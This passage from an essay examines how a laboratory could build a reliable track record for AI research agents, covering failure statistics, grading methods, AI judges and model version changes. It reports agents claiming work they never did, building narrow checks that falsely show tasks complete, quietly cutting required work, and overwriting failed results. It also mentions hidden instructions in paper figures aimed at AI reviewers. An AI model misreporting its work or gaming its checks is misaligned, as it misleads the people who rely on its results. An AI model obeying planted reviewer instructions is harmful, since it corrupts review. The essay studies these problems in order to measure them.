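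The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

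The same calculation requires a much shorter record for common failures. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a couple of million crash-free miles would be enough to show that driverless cars match them. Similarly, the laboratory can measure an agent's rate of ordinary mistakes within months, but it can't assume that an agent that makes few of them will also cause few disasters.

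On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to release. A record from 100,000 cars on public roads can exist only after someone has made that decision.

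Jones's objection is stronger for AI agents than for cars, since agents are easy to copy and many of their mistakes hurt nobody. If 300 laboratories used the same agent as much as this one does, it would complete 30,000 tasks in a month. Grading would then be the main obstacle, because at an hour per review one person would need about 17 years of full-time work, and the laboratories would have to agree on what counts as a serious error.

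Research agents are also much less reliable than aviation standards require, which makes their records more useful. Butler and Finelli put any system that fails more than once in 1,000 hours in their "low reliability" class, where ordinary testing works. An agent that makes a serious error in one task in 20 falls in that class unless its tasks are very long. A few hundred graded tasks are plenty to distinguish it from an agent that makes one in every five. The impossibility arguments apply to failures that the laboratory could hardly tolerate even once, such as an agent publishing its credentials or wrecking the training cluster. A record of 300 tasks without such a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

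### Adding what was known beforehand

Developers usually know something about a car before they put it on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that Kalra and Paddock's calculation wastes this knowledge, but also that a complete prior distribution usually contains assumptions nobody can justify. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the cars meet our engineering goal." Of the many priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

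For a clean record, the worst case is easy to describe. Let *ε* be the engineering goal and *p* the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The worst prior places all the good systems exactly at *ε* and all the bad ones just above *p*, where they are hardest to catch. After *n* clean miles or tasks, the odds that the system is good are then approximately

(odds beforehand) × *e*^(*n*(*p* − *ε*))

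Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human death rate and *ε* at a hundredth of it. An assessor who begins with 90% confidence (odds of 9 to 1) needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% (19 to 1), a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who begins with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

The same formula applies to the laboratory's 0.2% limit, again with a goal 100 times stricter. With 90% confidence beforehand, the agent would need about 380 clean tasks instead of 1,500, and with 10% confidence about 2,600.

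The result then depends on what justifies the 90% confidence beforehand. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety systems that stop the vehicle when its learned software goes wrong, since engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The laboratory can similarly limit overspending with a hard cap in the job queue that the agent cannot change. But no simple device stops an agent from drawing the wrong conclusion from an experiment, so high confidence beforehand would be hard to defend for false results, where the laboratory most needs it.

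Strong prior confidence also increases the evidence needed after a failure. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor starts at 90% confidence, the cars then cause one death, and the aim is to show a rate below about 4 deaths per billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion with a uniform prior. In the worst case, cars that meet the goal are so safe that they would almost never have caused the death, so the death is strong evidence that these cars don't meet it.

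Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, address a problem closer to the head's question. They find the lowest probability that the next *m* uses of a system all succeed, given its past successes and failures and some limited prior beliefs. Suppose the head is 50% confident that the agent practically never fails at a certain job, and has no other beliefs about it. By their formula, after *n* clean tasks the chance that the next *n* are also clean is at least 83%. With only 10% confidence it is at least 48%, about the same as with a uniform prior. In the 50% case, the failure rate that would lower the chance most is about 0.9/*n*, because an agent with that rate would complete the first *n* tasks without a failure fairly often but would still be likely to fail in the next *n*.

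Each guarantee holds only for the question its calculation was built for. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses the worst-case prior from one question for another will get answers that are too optimistic.

### What the calculations assume

Every calculation so far is based on the assumptions that the tasks are alike, failures are independent, the agent stays the same and someone notices every failure. Strigini concedes that assumptions of this kind are normally wrong for cars, but thinks the calculations are still useful, because a claim of great safety that fails even under ideal conditions can be rejected without considering real ones. But violations of these assumptions matter to a laboratory that wants to rely on an agent's record, and most of them make the agent look better than it is.

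Suppose an agent fails on 1% of routine tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 95% of its record is routine, its overall failure rate is about 2%. If a researcher is encouraged by that record and starts giving it work that is half unfamiliar, the rate rises to 10.5%, although the agent is no worse than before. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software reliability can be stated only for a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to measure how demanding one environment is compared with another. The researcher can at least count routine and unfamiliar tasks separately. If the agent completed 200 tasks without failure but only 20 were unfamiliar, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for unfamiliar tasks is about 14%.

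When failures are dependent, a record contains less evidence than its length suggests. Suppose the 200 clean tasks used ten datasets, with 20 tasks on each, and an agent that misunderstands a dataset gets all 20 wrong. The laboratory has then seen only ten independent successes, and the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is about 26% instead of 1.5%. Repeating the same task also adds less evidence than it seems to. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which models either passed every repeat of a task or failed every repeat in 83% of cases, when independence would predict about 60%. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work in which even small departures from independence had a large effect on conservative estimates.

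Agents change more often than most safety-critical software. The cautious response is to restart the count after each update, so that 50 clean tasks since the last one support a limit of 6% on the failure rate. A laboratory may prefer to carry over the old record, arguing that the new version is probably better, but even slight doubt about that means the new version needs a long record of its own. In the car example, 69 million miles by the old version are enough for both if the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. At 99% confidence, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its engineering goal but has only a belief that the new one is no worse than the old.

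Bug fixes are changes too, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Deciding to stop reviewing the agent's work also changes the conditions it works under.

Unnoticed failures are probably the biggest problem for research. If the reviewer catches only half of the serious errors, 200 apparently clean tasks support a limit of 3% rather than 1.5%, and the laboratory's 15 known errors suggest about 30 in total. If the reviewer can't recognise some type of error, a longer record won't show how often it occurs. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that 60% of car crashes go unreported, even though crashes leave physical evidence.

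Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, observe that cheap computers now allow very extensive simulated testing, so the number of trials is less of a limit than it was. Doubts about the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether an output was correct, then become relatively more important. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that other writers credit them with a fixed ceiling on what testing can prove, when they meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. For a research agent that produces 100 tasks a month, the oracle is a colleague who is tired and has only an hour to check the work. The quality of that checking is likely to limit the evidence long before the number of tasks does.

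### From short tasks to long ones

A record of short tasks leaves open how the agent would do on a long one. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a simple way to extrapolate. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and that the risk per hour never changes. Success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays. If *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is

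*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Task lengths here are the hours a person would need, as in METR's time horizons. For the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026, the formula gives 80% success on tasks of 8.7 hours, about a third of the horizon, and 99% success on tasks of 27 × log₂(1/0.99) hours, or about 23 minutes.

The risk per hour might not be constant, however. An agent could make most of its fatal mistakes early, by misreading the request, and be fairly safe afterwards. The Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, allows for this with a shape parameter *k*:

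*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

With *k* = 1 it is Ord's original curve. With *k* below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and with *k* above 1 it rises. In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found that *k* was below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the correction. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord put the typical value at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. For a horizon of 27 hours, these values give:

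| Shape | Length for 99% success | Length for 80% success | Success on an 80-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 (constant failure rate) | 23 minutes | 8.7 hours | 13% |
| *k* = 0.6 (typical agent) | 84 seconds | 4.1 hours | 26% |
| *k* = 0.37 (humans) | 1 second | 1.3 hours | 35% |

A lower *k* implies a better chance of success on long tasks and a worse chance on short ones. The data hardly support the 84-second figure, which would be alarming if they did. The Weibull curve must be wrong at the 99% level, at least for people, because a skilled person surely doesn't need a task to be as short as one second to succeed 99% of the time. METR's own curve fits slightly better and, Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible, but concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

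*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* also explains the data, without assuming a chain of steps. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's Elo rating. A longer task is like a stronger opponent, and the explanation doesn't depend on when during the task the agent failed. It fits the data about as well as a constant failure rate does.

Ruiqi Zhao has since shown that Hamilton's result doesn't support Ord's new conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within every task, with a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62% on two-hour tasks, 52% on four-hour tasks and 47% on eight-hour tasks. The decline flattens because by four hours the agent has failed most of the hard tasks but few of the easy ones. A fitted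 curve would have *k* below 1, even though the agent's failure rate doesn't fall during any task.

Running each task twice can distinguish between these explanations. If the failure rate within tasks is constant, the chance of passing a one-hour task both times equals the chance of passing a two-hour task once, however much the tasks vary. (For the invented agent, both are 62%.) If passing the one-hour task both times is more likely, the failure rate rises within tasks, and if it is less likely, the rate falls.

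Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no model with clear signs of a falling rate. For the five leading models in METR's older data release, including o3 and GPT-5, the results pointed to a rising rate. The newer release is less clear, with a rise in three of the five leading models for which Zhao could compare runs from different batches. When Zhao kept only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, the effect disappeared for all ten leading models in that release. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. A rising rate could mean that errors compound, or just that human time understates how much harder long tasks are for AI.

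If an agent's errors compound over a long project, the laboratory should split the project into pieces and have a fresh copy of the agent start each piece from checked results. But if agents get steadier as they go, each fresh start loses some of that steadiness. To find out which happens, someone would have to test agents on the same tasks at several lengths.

Predicting success on longer projects from the laboratory's record depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose its 300 tasks would each take a human about two hours, with the 5% failure rate. For a 40-hour project, a constant failure rate implies a 36% chance of success, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 implies 73%. Both curves fit the 300 short tasks equally well, but twenty graded 40-hour projects would usually be enough to tell them apart.

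## How research work is graded for the record

Twenty graded projects can distinguish those two curves only if someone can tell which projects succeeded. The laboratory's researcher spends about an hour checking each one, which is enough time to rerun a short analysis. But colleagues may discover a wrong conclusion only months later, when they try to build on it. Two competent reviewers can also disagree about whether an error is serious.

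Some results take a long time to grade. In September 2026, about 950 Claude agents took 21 hours to find an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Torres (2026), in *AGMAI advisory group, Millennium Problems for biology, autonomous research pipelines*, human scientists did all the biochemical work on the system and had not yet worked out its function. A grader that month could have recorded that the system exists, but not whether it matters.

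How surely someone can grade a piece of research depends mostly on the type of output. From easiest to hardest, the order is roughly this:

| Output | What the grader does | What can be wrong even if the work passes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Runs a proof checker | The formal theorem may differ from the claim in the paper |
| Code with tests | Runs the tests | The tests may miss the fault |
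| Reproducible computation | Reruns the code, or traces each number to a result file | The experiment may not answer the question |
| Interpretation | Reads the argument and tries other explanations | Graders may share a blind spot |
| Choice of question | Judges its importance, or waits | Experts may never agree |

### Proofs that need no trusted author

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that this takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer. In Lean, a widely used program for this, the author writes every definition and step in a formal language, and a component called the kernel accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. The kernel has no information about the author, so it treats a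 proof from a famous mathematician the same way as one from an agent with a terrible record. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result they use.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. There was no paper to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and describes four checks:

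- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

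None of these checks relied on Alpöge's reputation or Claude's.

The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. A slightly outdated version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency.

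A mismatch between the code and the paper is probably a more common problem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the same post, around 38 out of 290 papers have code that doesn't even state their main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

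A formal proof may establish the same theorem as a paper without following the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem stands because the Lean proof is complete in itself, but checking that proof doesn't show whether the paper's argument is correct. A record should therefore credit the agent with the formal theorem and leave the paper ungraded until someone has read it.

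In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. This is fair for a reader who only hears about the check, but the authority is a set of programs that anyone can rerun, so the reader still doesn't need an opinion of the proof's author. An agent's past proofs can help the head of the laboratory predict how often the agent will solve a problem, but they are irrelevant to whether its next checked proof is correct.

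### Comparing a paper with its code and logs

Very little of the laboratory's work could end in a formal proof. For experiments, the closest substitute is to compare the paper with the code and logs behind it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Into the Unknown* for 135 papers by AI agents. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents attempted each follow-up. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit.

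No answer key exists for research that nobody has done, so each scientist set out in advance what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. An AI model turned these conditions into a rubric of questions about the paper, and the scientists corrected the rubric. The integrity questions covered, for example, whether every reported number traced to a log and whether the code did what the paper described. The completeness questions covered required files, such as a plan written before the experiments. The sufficiency questions covered the scientist's conditions for success. The agents knew all the conditions from the start, and a paper was valid only if it passed every question.

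None of the 135 papers was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90, the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 reported work the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it.

All-or-nothing grading makes agents look worse than a question-by-question score would. In *Beyond fabrication*, a reanalysis of the same papers, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) counted 2,376 integrity questions, about 18 per paper. If an agent has an independent 98% chance of passing each question, it passes all 18 about 70% of the time. At 90%, it does so only 15% of the time. The real results are similar. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% of the questions and 73% of the papers, while Opus 5.5 passed 90% and 27%. A laboratory that stored only the verdict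 on each paper would have no record that Opus 5.5 usually gets most things right. But strict grading doesn't fully account for the low scores. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the sufficiency questions, the best agent still met that standard on just 4 of 15 papers.

The logs also show why a passing test is weak evidence if the agent wrote the test. Fable 5 planned to run four experiments in each of two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. It then built its completion check from that script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished even though four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 papers and found that in 58 of them the agent had similarly taken a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement.

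### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real numbers in the wrong place rather than inventions. One agent, for example, reported a standard deviation as if it were an average error. Another took its "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 from a line that recorded a running time of 1.57 seconds. The estimate is based on 256 numbers from 18 of the papers, which two annotators labelled. Of these, 211 were reported results. The annotators traced 158 of the results to the right source. Another 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and the annotators found no source for the other six. The 81% figure adjusts for the sampling method.

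The obvious automatic check, searching the agent's files for the number, therefore fails badly. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better one, which first finds every value in the result files that matches the reported number after rounding. It then scores each match by how many words its label shares with the text around the number in the paper:

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

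Here *C* is the set of words around the number, *E* is the set of words in the label and file path of the matching value, and the bars mean the number of words in a set. Finally, the program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the original number only if that number scores at least 0.12 and higher than all ten decoys.

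Of the 85 numbers the certification method certified in the labelled sample, 78 had the right source. But it certifies only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest are also correct, so a laboratory that counted every uncertified number as an error would wrongly penalise its agent. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all of the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. On a test set of 129 results, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were correct.

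Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is careless reporting rather than invention. Their sample supports this for decimals and percentages, but it excluded whole numbers, so it couldn't include a claim of ten repetitions when the logs show nine. False claims about how much work an agent did would often involve whole numbers. The distinction between carelessness and invention affects the remedy, because software that copies numbers straight from result files would prevent most misattribution but not invented work. It matters much less to the laboratory's colleagues, who would build on the wrong number either way.

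*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger study from November 2026, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. From the beginning, the agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Other agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested.

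But a paper can match its files perfectly even if the experiment was worthless. An agent that edited the project's journal read the code of three submissions and found that one script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer. A number from that script would still match its output file. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

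### When a model is the judge

GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* in 63 hours of computer time, far less than human experts would have needed. It was also the best-scoring model tested, and models can recognise and prefer their own writing, so there was reason to check its grades against human judgement. Lee and colleagues asked the original scientists to criticise three anonymous AI papers each. Among the criticisms the rubric covered, the judge agreed with 100% of those about whether the paper had met its goal, 80% about major weaknesses and 69% about scientific quality.

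This check is useful, but the papers came from Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it provides no evidence about how GPT-6 Astra grades its own work. Because it starts from the experts' criticisms, it also can't measure how often the judge fails a paper for something no expert would mind.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best results, so favouritism probably doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's lead. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents from its own developer, Anthropic, though with so few papers this could be chance. Nobody has settled which judge is closer to a human expert, so for now an agent's pass rate means little unless the judge is named.

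A judge may also look at too little of the paper. As the judge, GPT-6 Astra answered only two or three questions per paper about whether numbers were traceable, and Opus 5.5's papers did well on those questions. Yet the automatic check certified only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose integrity scores were about the same. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reports its main results carefully and the rest loosely.

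These judges could at least open the files. Reviewers that read only the text are much cheaper but much worse. The agents' journal in Ahmad and Schmidgall's study handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its text-only reviewers spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts are broken, an objection from such a reviewer raises the chance that the draft is broken from 50% to only 52%. The study also tested 21 text-only judges on papers with scrambled words, and all of them failed this basic test.

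Criticisms are far more informative once someone has tested them. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. An untested major criticism is therefore about as likely to overturn the conclusion as not, and a grader who records it as a serious error will often be wrong. Human referees also usually read only the text, so they may share some of these weaknesses.

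Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Torres (2026), in *Society of AI Scientists, GRH Polymath, literature tools benchmarked*, reports that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden instructions in the figures of published papers for AI reviewers to give positive assessments. Even without manipulation, high marks from AI reviewers are weak evidence. Google's research system ScientistTwo writes papers that AI reviewers score above human-written papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, but Torres points out that this is mainly AI reviewing AI.

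### Interpretations and choices of question

Even a full check of code and numbers misses many faults in research. In Ahmad and Schmidgall's study, 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect treated this as proof that no effect existed. In another case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service and interpreted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The numbers were presumably accurate in both cases.

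Expert graders also find subtler problems. One scientist in *Into the Unknown* agreed that a paper compared its method with earlier ones, but objected that the comparisons didn't explain why the method took the form it did. The AI judge had rated the same passages as substantive. Lee and colleagues accept that a rubric can't capture judgments like this and leave them to experts.

Comparisons with human work have the same problem. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's, a rating that came from two text-only models. They compared 202 agent studies with similar human preprints and scored the agents about two points higher out of ten on rigour. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first of the 35 laboratories, and papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly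 from the human ones.

The finding on novelty is more convincing because it rests on more than a general impression of quality. In continual learning, the study of models that keep learning without forgetting, 20% of 125 agent studies introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 90% of 166 conference papers by people. Conferences select for novelty, so the figure for everything people write on the subject would be lower, but selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

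Choosing a good question is the hardest skill to grade, because the grader has to predict what will turn out to matter. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that picks its own topics and writes finished papers on them. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly suitable for a workshop but low in novelty and generality. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions, and they may be unreliable. Bao, Wu and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists and found that automated judges of research ideas agreed only weakly with experts (*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 2026).

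Baig, Joren and Benton tested the same ability on AI safety research in *TASTE* (August 2026). Models chose the better of two research proposals, and the best model matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% range runs from about 50%, which is chance, to 70%. Humans matched the labels on an estimated 77% of pairs, so people also disagree with them about a quarter of the time. In Sarah Wang's November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and another, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

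One way around this is to choose questions with quick answers. In September 2026 Samuel Rodriques published twelve "Millennium Problems for biology", selected so that an ordinary laboratory can check any answer within days or weeks. This makes grading much easier, but a person has already done the hard work of choosing the questions, so an agent's record on them would show only how well it answers questions, not how well it picks them.

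### Citations and publication as grades

Journal decisions and citations are already grades of a sort, and a laboratory could save a lot of reviewing by using them instead. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested citations in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), using three large projects that had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the social sciences. Papers whose results failed to replicate had more citations than those whose results held up. The gap did not shrink after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the failed results mentioned the failure.

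Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards when a result is more interesting. Surprising results are more often wrong and also attract more attention, which could produce this pattern without anyone behaving badly. The study covers only a few fields, and it doesn't show that a rarely cited paper is more reliable. But citations clearly measure something other than reliability. They also take years to accumulate, and the laboratory will have replaced its agent by then.

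Publication isn't much better as a grade, since all of those failed results had passed peer review. Reviewers miss even simple errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an earlier study of psychology journals in which a program recalculated roughly 250,000 statistical results and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Papers that skip peer review need even more caution. Xena notes that three of the papers in OpenAI's October release, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

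### What an entry should contain

The laboratory's record so far consists of 300 grades, each either "serious error" or "no serious error". A more useful entry would look something like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether a lower learning rate prevents failed training runs; original request attached |
| Difficulty | Two hours for a skilled person, estimated beforehand; familiar dataset |
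| Evidence | Code and logs of all 12 runs, including 3 that crashed; each reported number linked to its run |
| Checker | One researcher, one hour; reran the analysis but did not repeat the training |
| Later corrections | Day 40: a colleague found that two runs had used the wrong data; grade changed from "no serious error" to "serious error" |

The entry has to include the original request because agents sometimes change the task. In 21 of the 64 runs Lee and colleagues examined, the agent cut the required work without permission. A grader who saw only the finished paper could easily have given full marks for an easier job. Recording difficulty before the work begins keeps the outcome from biasing the rating, since a task tends to look easy after someone has done it and hard after someone has failed.

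The record should include crashed and abandoned runs, since an agent that tries twelve times and reports the best result has shown less than one that succeeds on its first attempt. It should also state what the checker, whether a person or a program, did not examine. "Not checked" should be a possible grade, because otherwise unexamined work will count as a success.

The laboratory can estimate how many errors its checker misses by having a second person regrade a random sample. Suppose this person regrades 40 of the 285 pieces of work without a known error and finds serious errors in 4. That suggests the checker missed about 28 errors among the 285, which brings the total for all 300 tasks to about 43 and lowers the agent's estimated reliability from 95% to about 86%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be from about 73% to 92%. The 40 hours of regrading still change the estimate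 far more than another hundred tasks graded by the old checker would. The second grader should work differently from the first, because two reviewers who rely on the same AI model may miss the same errors.

The record should also include the date of each later correction. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 6% of its tasks, and the reviewer catches half of these errors immediately while the rest are found over the following year. The record will then show an error rate of 3% for the latest month's work and 6% for work from a year ago. The agent will seem to have halved its error rate even though it hasn't improved. To avoid this, the laboratory can compare grades at the same age, for example by using only the corrections that arrived within 90 days of each piece of work.

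## Whose record it is: models, versions and copies

The laboratory's 300 grades cover three months, and an agent can change a lot in that time. Suppose the developer updated the model in the second month and a researcher rewrote the agent's instructions in the third. The agent's name in the record stayed the same, but perhaps only the last 80 grades describe the version whose work the head is thinking of leaving unreviewed.

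A record could belong to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the scaffold, the instructions, the deployed combination of all three, or the operator. This choice determines what happens to the 300 grades when one part changes.

### What can change under one name

In March 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which changed the model's weights. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. On March 26 it introduced a bug that made the agent lose its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep messages short. By April 20 it had reversed all three.

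Anthropic's tests before release had shown no harm from the new instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. A laboratory could hardly detect a change of that size in its own record. If an agent's success rate fell from 95% to 92%, the laboratory would need about 1,000 graded tasks before the change and another 1,000 after it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

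Replacing the whole scaffold can have a much larger effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" means scaffold) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that swapping scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of hard tasks at the median, and that rerunning the same agent changed just as many. Random variation of that size can't explain a 34-point gap, so probably most decent scaffolds are about equally good and a few suit a particular model badly.

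An agent's average failure rate can also stay stable while the type of failure changes. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the model GLM failed about two-thirds of one group of cases in each of two scaffolds. Nearly all the failures in the first scaffold came from acting too early, while more than half in the second came from not acting at all. A laboratory would much rather have an agent that stalls than one that deletes the wrong files, but a record of passes and failures would look the same for both.

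A new scaffold has no standard correction either, because its effect seems to depend on the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. One was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy itself (82.1%). The scaffold made little difference to another model. With 156 cases per combination of model and scaffold, the evidence that models really differ in this way is only suggestive.

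New weights can make a model fail tasks it used to complete, even when the new version is better overall. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models across five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. On another programming test, the old model's confidence was little better than chance at predicting which solutions the update would break, which suggests that the losses weren't limited to problems it had barely solved. Larger models may lose fewer solutions, but a laboratory can't assume that an update won't affect its routine tasks.

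A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of ChatGPT-5, both run under the same name in OpenAI's developer interface, using simulated conversations with a troubled user. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different people ran the two tests, but GPT-4o got similar results both times, so the change of testers probably doesn't explain the reversal. The model's behaviour improved, but a track record from August would still have been wrong by October.

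A setting can also hide a change in the weights. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on harmful medical advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share of the training advice rose, but with reasoning on they looked normal until that share reached 90%. Ordinary updates are unlikely to do this much damage. But operators often shorten reasoning to save money, and a good record with reasoning on may be weak evidence of how the same model behaves with it off.

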